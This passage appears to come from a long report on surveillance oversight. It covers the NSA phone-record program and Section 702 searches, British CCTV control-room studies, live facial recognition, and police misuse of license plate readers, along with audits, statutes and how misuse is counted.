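Twelve cases in a decade is very few for an agency with tens of thousands of employees, but there were probably other employees who did not confess to misuse. In several of the twelve cases, the employee confessed, sometimes around a lie-detector test, to misuse that no audit had caught. Ellard did not link any of the cases to the section 215 phone records, which a small group of trained analysts searched.

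### How the phone-record program ended

Snowden's leaks made the program public in June 2013. The Oversight Board studied it with access to classified files and published its report in January 2014. The Board found no bad faith among the officials who ran the program, but concluded by three votes to two that section 215 did not authorize it and that the government should end it. The majority found no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation into a threat against the United States. The two dissenters thought the government's legal reading was reasonable and wanted to keep the program with more safeguards.

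The report supports Schlanger's view that it matters what overseers are allowed to question. The court and the NSA's compliance staff had policed the searches for seven years. The Board could also ask whether the program was worthwhile, and it answered within eight months of the leak. However, the Board does not deserve all the credit, since it began its study only after the leak.

President Obama reduced the three hops to two in 2014 and required the secret court's approval for each seed. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that section 215 had never allowed the program. More than a dozen judges of the secret court had decided otherwise, almost always after hearing only from the government.

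Congress then passed the USA Freedom Act of 2015, which left the records with the phone companies and let the NSA request those within two hops of a number the court had approved. This was much narrower than collecting everything, but the NSA still received 534 million call records in 2017, including duplicates, for 40 targets, an average of more than 13 million per target.

In 2018 the NSA announced that companies had sent it records it had no right to receive. It could not separate these from the lawful ones, so it deleted every record it had obtained under the 2015 law. It stopped the program in early 2019, and the legal authority expired in March 2020. The Oversight Board later reported that the program had cost $100 million over four years and produced 15 intelligence reports, only two of which had information the FBI did not already have.

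The NSA's deletion of the records counts against the theory that governments always keep the data they collect. But the deletion was easier because the records were nearly useless to the agency. A statute limited the data it could receive, the phone companies' systems could not reliably apply that limit, and nobody in the agency had much reason to fight for the program. Section 702 is a harder test because intelligence officials value it far more.

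### How section 702 works

Congress began legalizing the warrantless wiretapping in 2007 and added section 702 to FISA in 2008. Section 702 lets the NSA collect the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant for each person. According to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), the attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify once a year what kinds of intelligence they want. The FISA court reviews the certification and the rules for choosing targets, handling data and searching it. Analysts then pick the targets themselves, usually by email address or phone number. There were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 291,824 the year before.

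The database includes Americans' communications with targets, who need not be suspected of anything. The FBI receives data only for targets relevant to its national security investigations, about 3 percent of all targets. It can search that data for an American by name, phone number or email address. Critics call these "backdoor searches" because agents would need a warrant or a FISA order to intercept the same communications directly.

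The court has sometimes refused the government. In February 2025 it rejected a new certification for intelligence on drug trafficking because the NSA's and CIA's rules did not protect Americans strictly enough. It approved the certification in April after the agencies tightened their rules, so a program that officials had defended mainly as a tool against terrorism now also covers drug trafficking.

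In a 2011 ruling for the court, Judge John Bates found that the NSA was collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year, because its taps on internet cables captured some messages in bundles that its equipment could not separate. The agency was also collecting messages that merely mentioned a target's address. It stopped collecting these in 2017, after analysts repeatedly broke the rules for searching that material.

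### Improper searches by the FBI

The Intercept (2019) reported that the FBI ran about 3.1 million searches for Americans in 2017, compared with 7,500 by the CIA and NSA together. Judge James Boasberg ruled that many of the FBI's searches had no proper justification. In March 2017, for example, the FBI searched for more than 70,000 identifiers of people with access to its own buildings and systems, against the advice of its lawyers.

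A later opinion, from April 2022, covered more than 278,000 improper searches. One analyst looked for foreign influence by searching for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, but only eight of the identifiers had enough ties to foreign activity to justify a search. Agents also searched for 133 people arrested during the protests after the police killing of George Floyd, and for people suspected of taking part in the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol.

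These targets resemble those in the wiretapping archives. Unlike in the campaign against King, however, most of the agents seem to have misunderstood the standard or searched out of habit, and there is no sign that the White House was asking for gossip. The records can't rule out political surveillance, because it might pass an audit if it had a plausible written justification.

The FBI's software encouraged agents to search section 702 data by including it whenever they looked someone up, unless they opted out. In mid-2021 the FBI required agents to opt in instead. It also required a lawyer's approval for searches of 100 or more terms at a time, and later a written justification for each search for an American. FBI auditors found that 82 percent of sampled searches complied with the rules in the year before these changes and 96 percent in the months after.

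### Why the count fell

The reported number of Section 702 searches fell from as many as 3.4 million in 2021 to 5,518 in 2024, a factor of about 600. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* traces much of the decline. *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, a government fact sheet, gives the figure needed to isolate the effect of a change in how searches were counted.

| Period | Reported searches for Americans | Fall from the row above | Main change |
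|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Up to 3.4 million | | New default from the middle of the year |
| 2022, old method | About 200,000 | 17-fold | New default and approval rules all year |
| 2022, new method | 119,383 | 1.7-fold | Repeated searches for the same term count once |
| 2023 | 57,094 | 2-fold | More training and internal checks |
| 2024 | 5,518 | 10-fold | New statute from April; some searches uncounted |
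| 2025 | 7,413 | Rise of 34 percent | FBI switches off the uncounted tool early in the year |

The first drop, from 2021 to 2022, overstates the effect of the new default because the 2021 count included about 1.9 million search terms connected with possible victims of foreign hackers, which the FBI ran in a few very large batches early that year. Without those, the number fell about sevenfold. That is still a large effect for a setting in a search form and some approval rules, and it came almost three years before Congress acted. The law also played a part, since the court's findings and the Justice Department's audits had pushed the FBI to make the changes.

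Much of this decline probably came from ending unnecessary searches. An agent who looked up a burglary suspect in 2020 may not have had foreign intelligence in mind. So the drop in searches overstates any drop in abuse, and the share of improper searches is a better measure. The Justice Department's inspector general put compliance at 98.6 percent in October 2025. If that rate applied to the 7,413 terms, about 100 were improper.

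Supporters of the statute cite the tenfold drop in FBI searches in 2024. The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which took effect that April, required a supervisor or lawyer to approve every FBI search for an American and ordered the Justice Department to audit those searches. It also banned most searches made only to find evidence of a crime. According to ODNI, the CIA, the NSA and the National Counterterrorism Center, which did not face the new approval rules, used 3,755 American search terms in 2023 and 7,845 in 2024. The comparison is rough, but their use doubled while the FBI's fell by 90 percent, so a general lack of interest in Americans can't explain the FBI's decline.

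Some agents may have become afraid to search. FBI employees told the inspector general that "audit fatigue" had made some colleagues avoid section 702 data altogether. If the searches they gave up would have been useful, the reform had a drawback that the compliance rate does not measure.

### Searches through filters

In August 2024, four months after the statute passed, Justice Department lawyers learned that FBI agents had another way to find Americans' messages. An agent looking at a foreign target's communications could open a list of the people in contact with that target, pick an American and read the messages between them. The FBI regarded this as filtering results it had already retrieved, so it did not count the searches, and agents probably did not record reasons or get approval for them. The FBI disabled the tool in early 2025 and later introduced a rebuilt version.

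Just Security argues that the real totals for 2024 and 2025 are therefore unknown. About 52,000 uncounted searches would offset the entire drop in 2024. Nobody has shown that there were that many, and the tool may also have been in use in 2023, which would make that year's figure too low as well. The Justice Department told the court it lacked the historical data to check. Part of the rise in 2025 could be searches that agents had previously made through the filter.

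This is much the same failure as the alert list of 2009. In both cases a rule governed a named act, which was access to "archived" data for the alert list and a "query" for the filter. Engineers had built a tool that did nearly the same thing in another way, and the agency decided that the rule's wording did not cover it. Outsiders took years to find the alert list, and how long they took to find the filter is unknown. Every limit on searches has this weakness, because software can reach the same record in many ways. A limit on what the agency stores does not require anyone to list all those ways.

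The problem continued into 2026. On March 17 the court approved another year of surveillance but objected to filter tools that analysts were using. The FBI and the NSA both use such tools, according to The American Prospect (2026). VPNLab's *Senators* (2026), which summarizes reporting by WIRED and the *New York Times*, reports that the court treated use of the tools as searches of Americans and ordered the agencies to rebuild the tools. The Justice Department is appealing parts of the ruling.

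The public cannot read the opinion. Senator Wyden (2026) told colleagues in June that it describes "serious abuses" of section 702, and put the details in a classified letter. In 2025 the government published the court's annual opinion after 178 days, within the 180-day limit (ODNI, 2025), but in 2026 it missed the September 13 deadline. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) sued for the opinion on November 24.

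### Fewer overseers

The Oversight Board might have examined these tools, but it has had too few members to make official decisions since January 2025, when President Trump dismissed its three Democratic members. Such decisions require three members, and only one remained. Judge Walton, who had handled the alert list violations, ruled in May 2025 that two of the dismissals were unlawful, but an appeals court suspended his ruling.

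In 2023 a majority of the Board recommended requiring a judge's approval for the FBI's searches for information about Americans. After the dismissals, the Board still published a review in September 2025, which found that the agencies had updated their privacy procedures as a 2022 executive order required. The review addressed compliance on paper, the kind of question Schlanger considers too narrow. The FBI also closed its Office of Internal Auditing in 2025 and moved the work to another division. The office's audits had supplied much of the evidence that the FBI's reforms worked.

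It is too early to say whether abuse has increased as a result, and because fewer people are checking, the published record may not show an increase.

### The lapse of June 2026

Congress gave section 702 an expiry date to force itself to reconsider the program, and the section expired on June 12, 2026. Compliance failures in earlier years had not been enough to make it lapse. Sledge reports that Democratic support collapsed after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyal housing official, to run the intelligence director's office temporarily (*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). Trump also demanded that Congress attach a voting bill to the renewal, though the bill did not have enough votes (Masnick and Cushing, *backdoor searches*). Lawmakers reacted more strongly to who would hold the power than to years of evidence about how the FBI had used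 it, which fits the political theory.

Surveillance under section 702 continued after the lapse. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that orders already in force continue until they expire, and the court's approval of March 2026 lasts until March 17, 2027. Companies must still comply and are still protected from lawsuits. If the approval runs out without a new law, the government will generally need an individual order for each target, backed by probable cause. It had 606 targets under such orders in 2025, compared with nearly 350,000 under section 702. Some collection could continue under other legal authority, however. Two Republican committee chairs asked the administration in June to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary.

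The main dispute is whether the FBI should need a warrant to search section 702 data for Americans' communications. A proposal to require one failed in the House by a single vote in 2024. CSIS's *Section 702* argues that the government does not need a warrant to read information it already lawfully holds, and compares the searches to an FBI agent getting a suspect's tax returns from the IRS. The comparison is awkward because sharing tax records is strictly limited. The court that oversees section 702 has repeatedly sided with the government on whether the Constitution requires a warrant. But in January 2025 a federal district court ruled that the FBI's warrantless searches for one defendant's communications had violated the Fourth Amendment, according to the ACLU (2026). An appeals court heard the case in April 2026.

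Officials used to object that warrants would overwhelm the courts. Just Security argues that the FBI's own low numbers weaken this objection. Most proposals would let an agent first check whether an American had been in contact with a target, which would eliminate 62 to 98 percent of the applications. Based on the 2025 figures, about 150 to 2,800 applications a year would remain. The secret court issued 278 orders based on probable cause that year, so it could manage the lower number but would need more judges for the higher one.

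Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, want to renew section 702 before Democrats take control of both chambers in the new Congress. Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported a plan to add the renewal to the annual defense bill, although neither chamber's version had it by late October. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a summary published on December 4, treated the outcome as undecided.

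## Observation inside CCTV control rooms

Outsiders know about abuses in American intelligence programs largely because software logged the searches and lawyers had to report the ones that broke the rules. In 1990s Britain, by contrast, a street camera operator could follow a stranger through a town center for ten minutes, and the tape would show the stranger but not who had steered the camera or why. Researchers therefore had to sit next to operators to learn how they used the cameras.

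### Many cameras, few eyes

Closed-circuit television (CCTV) sends pictures to private screens instead of broadcasting them. In a town-center system, the screens are in a control room, where a few operators choose which cameras to watch and can turn them or zoom in. Recorders run all the time, but the pictures make poorer evidence if no operator was steering the camera. According to counts cited in *Behind the Camera* (Baillie, 2019), the number of British towns and cities with public cameras rose from two in 1987 to 39 in 1993 and 167 by 1997.

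A system of 20 cameras, each taking 25 frames a second, produces 43 million pictures a day. Norris and Armstrong use this total in *CCTV and the Social Structuring of Surveillance* to show why operators must ignore nearly everyone. This shortage of attention protected most passers-by, much as the labor of listening once protected most telephone callers. But operators still had to decide whom to watch, and the shortage did little to protect people who fitted their idea of a suspect.

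### Whom the operators watched

The criminologists Clive Norris and Gary Armstrong observed three control rooms between May 1995 and April 1996. One covered the commercial center of a large city with 32 cameras, another an affluent county town with more than 100, and the third a run-down inner-city high street with 16. They shadowed 25 operators for 592 hours. They recorded a "targeted surveillance" whenever an operator watched a person or group for more than a minute, or when someone outside the room, such as the police, asked for the surveillance. They counted 888 of these, one every 40 minutes on average.

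Of the identifiable main targets, 93 percent were male, 39 percent were teenagers and 31 percent were black. Operators watched black people 1.5 to 2.5 times as often as expected from their share of the local population.

The researchers also classified the reason for each surveillance, counting 30 percent as related to crime and 22 percent as related to disorder. They defined crime-related broadly, so a youth crouching beside a car counted even if he was probably tying his shoelaces. The largest category, at 36 percent, was "no obvious reason", meaning the target had done nothing suspicious and was not a known offender. The share of surveillance in this category varied greatly between groups.

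| People watched | Share watched for no obvious reason |
|---|---|
| Teenagers | 65% |
| People over 30 | 21% |
| Black people | 68% |
| White people | 35% |
| Men | 47% |
| Women | 16% |

(Since 93 percent of the targets were male, the figures for men and women imply an average of about 45 percent. That is higher than the overall 36 percent, probably because the table leaves out surveillances with no identifiable person.)

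In one case, two operators saw a pair of young men in a shopping street exchange a slip of paper and a handshake. One of the men was black, and the operators suspected a drug deal. They followed him on camera to a clothes shop and watched the door in case he ran out with stolen goods, then zoomed in and saw that he worked there.

A minority of operators used racist slurs, and more held negative stereotypes about black youths. The pattern came from instructions as well as individual prejudice. At the inner-city site, the police officer who had set up the scheme told both shifts to prioritize black youths. Operators there concentrated on one junction with a row of bus stops where black teenagers gathered after school, and hardly monitored most of the other cameras.

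Norris and Armstrong argue that the arrests did not justify these choices. Black people made up 32 percent of targets but 9 percent of those arrested, and teenagers made up 39 percent of targets but 18 percent of those arrested. This argument is weaker than it looks because the comparison may rest on about a dozen arrests. People in their twenties made up the other 82 percent of arrests, and one, two and nine people out of 11 would give 9, 18 and 82 percent. The figures on reasons are much better evidence because they rest on hundreds of cases.

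It is debatable how much of this was abuse. An operator who followed a boy in a baseball cap would have said he was preventing crime, which was the purpose of the system. But the code of practice for one northern city's cameras ruled out "deliberate monitoring of people going about their daily business", and much of what the researchers recorded plainly broke that rule.

### Voyeurism, and the effect of being observed

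The clearest abuse was voyeurism, which accounted for 10 percent of the targeted surveillances of women and 15 percent of those that operators started on their own initiative. Women were the main target in only 7 percent of all cases, or about 50, so the 10 percent represents about five incidents. In nearly 600 hours of observation, operators watched just one woman for her own protection, as she walked to and from a cash machine.

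The figure of five is probably too low. At one site, night-shift staff regularly watched couples have sex in parked cars and compiled a tape of highlights for colleagues who had missed them. An operator said that police officers in the communications office sometimes phoned to ask for these pictures when they were bored, which would make them unreliable as an outside check on the control room.

Legal records would have contained almost none of this, because the people in the cars did not know about the camera and so could not complain. Records also leave out what operators decide not to do. One night an operator and several police officers cheered and booed as they watched a couple argue in the street. They saw the man hit the woman, but nobody sent help or arrested him. In another case an operator asked the police to check the license plate of a young black man in a convertible, because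 she believed that men like him did not earn their money through hard work. A log of police computer searches might have shown the check, but probably not her reason for it.

Being observed can change how operators behave. Some presumably behaved better with an academic beside them, which would make the counts too low, while others showed off. The operator who pointed his camera at the parked cars did so on a first night shift, when he was keen to show the researcher everything the job involved, and he might not have done it without an audience. Long visits reduce both problems, and the researchers spent an average of about three shifts with each operator. They also gave the sites false names, which probably made the staff more candid but prevented victims and auditors from following up the findings.

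### Rules that operators rarely read

When Norris and Armstrong did their fieldwork, Britain had almost no law specific to CCTV. The Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994 gave councils the power to install cameras but hardly regulated their use, and the data protection law of the time covered computer records but not ordinary videotape.

Geoffrey Peck's case shows how little protection this gave. In August 1995 a council camera in Brentwood, Essex, filmed him in the street with a knife shortly after he had tried to kill himself. The operator alerted the police, who got him help. But the council then released pictures to the media to publicize its camera system, and people who knew Peck recognized him on television. The English courts held that the council had acted lawfully, but in 2003 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the disclosure had violated his right to a private life.

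By then the Data Protection Act 1998, in force since 2000, covered most CCTV footage. It required a system's owner to specify its purpose and keep footage no longer than necessary, and it let people request copies of footage of themselves. The data protection regulator also issued a code of practice for cameras. The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 required public authorities to get authorization for planned covert surveillance of a particular person.

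*Assessing the impact of CCTV* (Gill and Spriggs, 2005) provides the best evidence on whether these rules reached control room staff. The researchers evaluated 13 camera projects for the Home Office, the British interior ministry, and spent 462.5 hours observing control rooms. All 13 rooms had a code of practice, but staff rarely read it, and many operators said they did not know it existed. Many codes quoted data protection principles without explaining how they applied to operating a camera. One operator who had not read the code thought that most of it was common knowledge, "like not looking through someone's window". Operators spoke better of formal training courses, which had taught some of them what they could and couldn't look at, but most felt they had too little training.

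Supervision was also limited. Only five of the 13 schemes had appointed a project manager with previous CCTV experience. Six of the rooms had no staff for part of the day, and one showed 148 cameras on ten monitors. Operators found 74 percent of incidents without a call from the police or a shop, so they still chose most of their targets themselves.

In 2012 Parliament passed the Protection of Freedoms Act, the first statute with specific rules for public cameras. It required the home secretary to publish a code of practice and appoint a Surveillance Camera Commissioner. Police forces and councils in England and Wales must "have regard to" the code, and courts may take a failure to do so into account. But ignoring the code is not in itself an offense or grounds for a lawsuit, and the Act gave the commissioner no power to inspect a control room or fine its owner.

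### The study nobody repeated

To find out whether these laws reduced abuse, researchers would have to return to control rooms and count again. Gill and Spriggs came close, though they were evaluating whether cameras cut crime rather than whether operators misused them. Their observers used the same one-minute rule as Norris and Armstrong and noted whom operators watched and, where they could tell, why. About a third of incidents related to identifiable offenses, similar to the 30 percent that Norris and Armstrong had classed as crime-related. This hints that operators' habits had not changed much, but the two studies used different definitions and sites.

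Baillie found that researchers did most control-room studies between 1990 and 2005 and have done very few since. *Not the Usual Suspects* (2010) combined observation in 13 control rooms with interviews of 38 operators, but it examined how system design affects their performance. Baillie's own study relied on interviews in a single room, and operators are unlikely to volunteer that they follow people for no reason. Sætnan, Lomell and Wiecek, in *Controlling CCTV in Public Spaces*, drew on observation of four rooms in Norway and Denmark, where British statutes do not apply. No published study appears to have repeated the British count of who is watched, and why, since the 2012 act.

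Nobody can therefore say whether regulation worked. A lack of recent scandals proves little, since the abuses of 1995 came to light only because a researcher was in the room. Even if researchers spent another 592 hours in control rooms and found two cases of voyeurism instead of five, the drop could be due to chance. If nothing had changed, they would still find two or fewer cases about one time in eight. They could measure a change in surveillance for "no obvious reason" much more reliably, because it is so common. But they would still struggle to attribute that change to the law, because digital recording and budget cuts after 2008 changed control rooms over the same years.

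### What masking can prevent

Some camera systems include a technical limit called privacy masking. An installer marks an area such as a bedroom window, and the software keeps it covered with a solid block as the camera turns and zooms. The operator cannot see behind the block, regardless of the code of practice or the level of supervision.

In a well-known British case from 2006, a court jailed two council operators in Merseyside who had used a street camera to watch a naked woman in her flat. A mask might have prevented this. But masks cover only places, so they would not have protected the women whom operators ogled in the street in Norris and Armstrong's study, or the teenagers at the bus stops. Anyone with the administrator's password can also usually remove the masks. Newer software can blur every person on the screen until an authorized user reveals them, but this would also make it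 harder for operators to spot a crime as it happens.

### Cameras that check every face

Live facial recognition checks everyone who passes the camera, which removes the limit that human attention placed on operators. In 1995, operators picked out somebody every 40 minutes. The software finds each face in the video, converts it into a set of numbers and compares these with the numbers for faces on a police watchlist. If the similarity exceeds a chosen threshold, the system alerts officers, who decide whether to stop the person. A lower threshold finds more wanted people but also flags more people who are not on the watchlist.

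Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the London police's facial recognition trials in 2018 and 2019. Their 2019 report analyzed 42 matches. Officers rejected 16 as not credible, lost four people in the crowd and stopped the other 22, 14 of whom were the wrong person. The remaining eight, 19 percent of the 42 matches, were confirmed as correct. The police preferred to divide the errors by the number of faces scanned, which gave an error rate of about one in 1,000. Both calculations were valid, but the first is more relevant to someone an officer has just stopped.

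The observers also found that officers tended to trust the computer and act on its matches, although human judgment was supposed to be the safeguard. Some officers treated avoiding the cameras as suspicious, much as the operators of the 1990s had distrusted people in hats and hoods. The watchlists contained out-of-date entries, so officers stopped people over matters the courts had already dealt with. Fussey and Murray thought a court might well find the trials unlawful.

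In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police, partly because the force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. Police forces wrote tighter policies and kept using the cameras.

Facial recognition now makes far fewer mistakes. Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026) reports that railway police in London spent £320,000 on a trial that scanned more than 500,000 faces and produced one false match, but led directly to no arrests. The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, made more arrests using cameras mounted on lampposts and similar structures in Croydon, south London. According to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), more than 470,000 people passed those cameras in six months and police made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 people.

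As facial recognition makes fewer errors, the choice of watchlist matters more. Comparing every face with the same list could be fairer than leaving an operator to pick out whoever looks suspicious, and the system can log each alert for an auditor. But the police still decide whose faces go on the list and which neighborhoods get the cameras. A force that wanted to find protesters would no longer be limited by how many operators it had to look for them.

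### A law still on its way

Britain still has no statute specifically for police facial recognition. The government consulted on one from December 2025 to February 2026 and set out its plans in November. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) describes existing requirements as a "vast patchwork". Under the proposed law, police could use the technology only where they believe wanted people could be present. An independent watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that breaks the rules from using it. The government is also paying to triple the number of vans that carry the cameras.

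William Webster, the current Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans but wanted more detail on the watchdog's powers and budget. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he called for powers to audit and inspect, which the 2012 act had left out. He had also watched recent deployments and found that practice differed between forces.

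On November 17 Webster was still waiting for the government to put the bill before Parliament. The Metropolitan Police planned to have cameras running in the West End and Soho by the end of the year, so the cameras would probably be in use well before the law took effect.

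## Access logs of police databases and license plate readers

Police databases, unlike the control rooms of the 1990s, usually have an access log that automatically records who searched, when and for what stated reason. In principle, an auditor can use the log to find misuse without having watched the user.

In 2016 the Associated Press tried to count how often American police misused their databases by requesting disciplinary records from agencies in all 50 states and about three dozen large police departments. Between 2013 and 2015, more than 325 employees resigned or were suspended or fired for misusing databases, and more than 250 others received milder discipline. Their targets included romantic partners, neighbors and journalists. The AP thought the true number was far higher, because many agencies kept poor records and much misuse went unnoticed. The databases in that count mostly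 held facts such as home addresses and criminal histories, but license plate readers have since added records of people's movements.

### From the camera to the log

A plate reader uploads each picture and its location within seconds, according to the Institute for Justice, a law firm that is suing two cities over the cameras. Software on a server then extracts the plate number and other details. Flock's software also recognizes dents and bumper stickers, so an officer can search for a white minivan without knowing its plate. In September 2026, journalists analyzed data that hackers had copied from one Flock camera. *The Trouble With Flock Cameras Is Much Bigger Than Just Overreach* (2026), a Factkeepers essay by the criminal procedure scholar Henry Fradella, reports that the camera had logged roughly 50,200 vehicles in about 21 days, or 2,400 a day.

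Each police department decides whether to share its cameras with other agencies, so an officer in a town with ten cameras may be able to search tens of thousands. The officer types in a plate number and a reason, and needs neither a warrant nor a supervisor's approval. Since December 2025, the officer must also pick a type of offense from a menu, according to Colwell's *Update to California Agencies from Flock Safety*. The officer can also put a plate on a "hot list" and get an alert whenever a camera reads it.

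The system permanently logs every search, but the reasons officers enter are often useless. The Institute for Justice found through its lawsuit that the three most common reasons in Norfolk, Virginia, were "cj," "stolen" and "inv," which together accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years. One officer repeatedly entered "la la la la" without anyone noticing.

The number of searches also makes the logs hard to audit. Users searched San Jose's database about 15,000 times a day in late 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Police Surveillance Abuse Exposed as Officers Face Allegations*. An auditor who spent ten seconds on each search would need almost 42 hours to read one day's log.

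### What the counts of 2026 measure

In August 2026 the *Washington Post* reported that authorities had charged at least 50 officers with misusing plate readers or accused them of it. In 26 of the cases, the alleged targets were partners, former partners, former partners' new partners or women the officers wanted to meet. Flock's system was involved in 46 of the cases, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's reprint of the investigation, *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026). By late September the *Post*'s count had risen to at least 100 police employees.

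One of the 50 was the police chief of Braselton, Georgia. He looked up the cars of his ex-girlfriend and her teenage daughter roughly 600 times, often between midnight and 4 a.m. The ex-girlfriend installed cameras at home and asked a mechanic three times to check her car for trackers. A judge refused her a restraining order because she could not prove that the chief was still stalking her. The log contained the evidence she needed, but the chief ran the department that kept it. She learned the extent of his searches from Have I Been Flocked, a website that compiles logs released under public records laws. State agents arrested the chief in November 2025, and he died before his trial.

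The Institute for Justice compiles a longer list from news reports and public records. It covers only fixed cameras, not those on police cars. The list had more than 140 incidents when the institute's *Public Interest Law Firm Releases New Page Tracking License Plate Reader Abuse* (2026) announced it on August 12, and 279 by mid-October. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) sorts the incidents into four categories.

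| Category | What it covers | Is it surveillance abuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Stalking | Tracking a partner, romantic rival or relative | Yes, nearly always insider misuse |
| Non-law-enforcement use | Personal or unspecified misuse | Usually, though details are often missing |
| Other misuse | Policy violations, unauthorized sharing and the like | Often, and sometimes institutional |
| Error | Misread plates and misinterpreted data | No |

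About one entry in eight records an error rather than someone using the cameras for an improper purpose. Police have held innocent drivers at gunpoint because of such errors. The incidents also vary enormously in size. Five officers fired in Albany, Georgia, account for five entries, while more than 1.6 million searches of San Francisco's data by out-of-state agencies count as one. Another entry concerns a deputy who looked himself up. The total is therefore a poor measure of how much harm the cameras have done, though the individual cases are useful evidence of how misuse happens and who finds it.

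Supervisors were rarely the first to find misuse. Ingraham reports that internal investigations uncovered only a few of the stalking cases and that most emerged after victims complained. Reporters found others by looking for odd patterns in public logs. Indianapolis police did not regularly audit searches until the *Post* asked about thousands that one officer had run. The audit that followed found alleged misuse by four more officers.

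### The audit tool and the arrests

In April 2026 Flock introduced Audit Assistance, software that looks for suspicious patterns such as repeated searches for the same car or searches by off-duty officers. More than a third of its customers had turned it on by August 13, when Flock's chief executive announced that all police customers would have to use it by the end of the year. According to *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (Langley, 2026), the system will also lock out a user who behaves abnormally until an administrator has reviewed the searches. Officers will have to enter a case code for each search except in emergencies, and the system will flag emergency searches for review.

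*Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool* (Croft, 2026) reports many firings and arrests after Flock introduced its audit tool, especially in Georgia. Albany fired five officers after the software flagged their searches. Savannah fired six employees, and its mayor said, "The safeguards worked." DeKalb County suspended eight employees after an audit.

The arrests do show that the software can find misuse. They don't show whether misuse is rising or falling, because the number of known cases depends on two things:

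known cases = actual cases × share detected

Suppose a state has 100 cases of misuse a year and detects 10 percent of them. It then introduces audits, which deter half the offenders and raise the detection rate to 30 percent.

| | Before audits | After audits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual cases | 100 | 50 |
| Share detected | 10% | 30% |
| Known cases | 10 | 15 |
| Undetected cases | 90 | 35 |

Misuse has fallen by half, but newspapers will report a 50 percent increase. The number of known cases rises whenever the share detected grows by a larger factor than misuse shrinks. Conversely, if misuse doubled to 200 cases while neglect of the logs cut detection to 4 percent, only eight cases would be known, and misuse in the state would appear to have fallen.

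Flock's supporters make a related mistake when they treat the known cases as the total. David Ulevitch, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in Flock, called them "an infinitesimally small number" relative to the number of American officers. The ACLU (2026) replied that nobody knows whether the audits catch 95 percent of violators or 5 percent. The *Post*'s 100 employees would imply about 105 offenders in the first case and 2,000 in the second. Flock has about 140,000 active users, so that is the difference between roughly one user in 1,300 and one in 70. (This is a rough comparison, because the cases span several years and a few involve other companies' systems.)

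Jarrett (2026) reported in *Database Shows Abuse of License Plate Readers; Police Defend Their Use* that Georgia had 57 of the 170 incidents on the Institute for Justice's list in late August. That is a third of the total, for a state with about 3 percent of the country's population. Georgia's officers probably don't misuse plate readers ten times as often as officers elsewhere, though they may do so somewhat more often. Flock started in Atlanta, misuse of plate readers is a separate crime in Georgia, and the state's investigation bureau announces arrests in press releases. All three would increase the number of known cases.

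A fairer test would check a random sample of searches against case files, as the FBI's auditors did with section 702 searches. Another useful measure is how many improper searches an officer runs before someone stops them. Two Savannah officers each allegedly ran at least 400. If the new lockouts work, officers should be stopped after a few, whether arrests rise or fall.

### Penalties, audits and deletion

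At least eight states had made misuse of plate readers a crime by August 2026, but California had not. In September, San Jose police said that an officer had searched for a woman who had accused his cousin of domestic violence, and had told the cousin where she was. The department fired the officer. Prosecutors did not charge him, partly because California's law on unauthorized database searches doesn't cover plate reader data, according to *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech* (Lartey, 2026).

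Despite the gap in California's law, a jury there convicted a former deputy of stalking and unauthorized access to electronic data, among other charges, after he used Flock in a campaign against his former fiancée. He received six years in prison. In Idaho, a sheriff searched for his wife's car hundreds of times and said he was checking the system's reliability. The attorney general said his office lacked authority to prosecute because such misuse was not a "standalone crime". A law that makes misuse itself a crime therefore matters most when an officer has run searches but has not yet threatened or followed anyone.

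By August, thirteen states required audits. On September 30, Missouri's governor, Mike Kehoe, ordered police agencies to audit searches monthly, record a "legitimate purpose" for each search and delete data within 30 days unless it belongs to an active investigation. He also asked legislators to put the rules into law with serious penalties.

A monthly audit should catch a stalker much sooner than a victim's complaint would, provided the auditor is honest and the log identifies the right user. Neither condition is certain. A Milwaukee detective who was investigating a colleague's misuse of Flock now faces charges of misusing it himself, and in a small department the chief may well be the administrator who reviews suspicious searches. An Indianapolis officer allegedly used another officer's login to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times.

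Deleting old license plate records limits what an officer can find. Suppose a woman's car passes four cameras a day. The table shows how many past sightings an officer could retrieve at any moment, and how often the officer would have to search to see all of them.

| Data kept for | Who uses or proposes it | Sightings available | Searches needed to miss nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Missouri's limit, Flock's old default | 120 | One every 30 days |
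| 7 days | Flock's new default | 28 | One a week |
| 48 hours | ACLU's recommendation | 8 | One every two days |
| 3 minutes | New Hampshire's law, Wyoming's proposal | Usually none | 480 a day |

Cutting storage of plate scans from 30 days to seven protects people from an officer who searches once out of curiosity. It does little against the officers whose abuse was reported in the news, because they often searched several times a week and would have missed almost nothing. Under a three-minute limit, a stalker would have to add the victim's plate to the hot list, where an auditor can find it more easily than one search among thousands.

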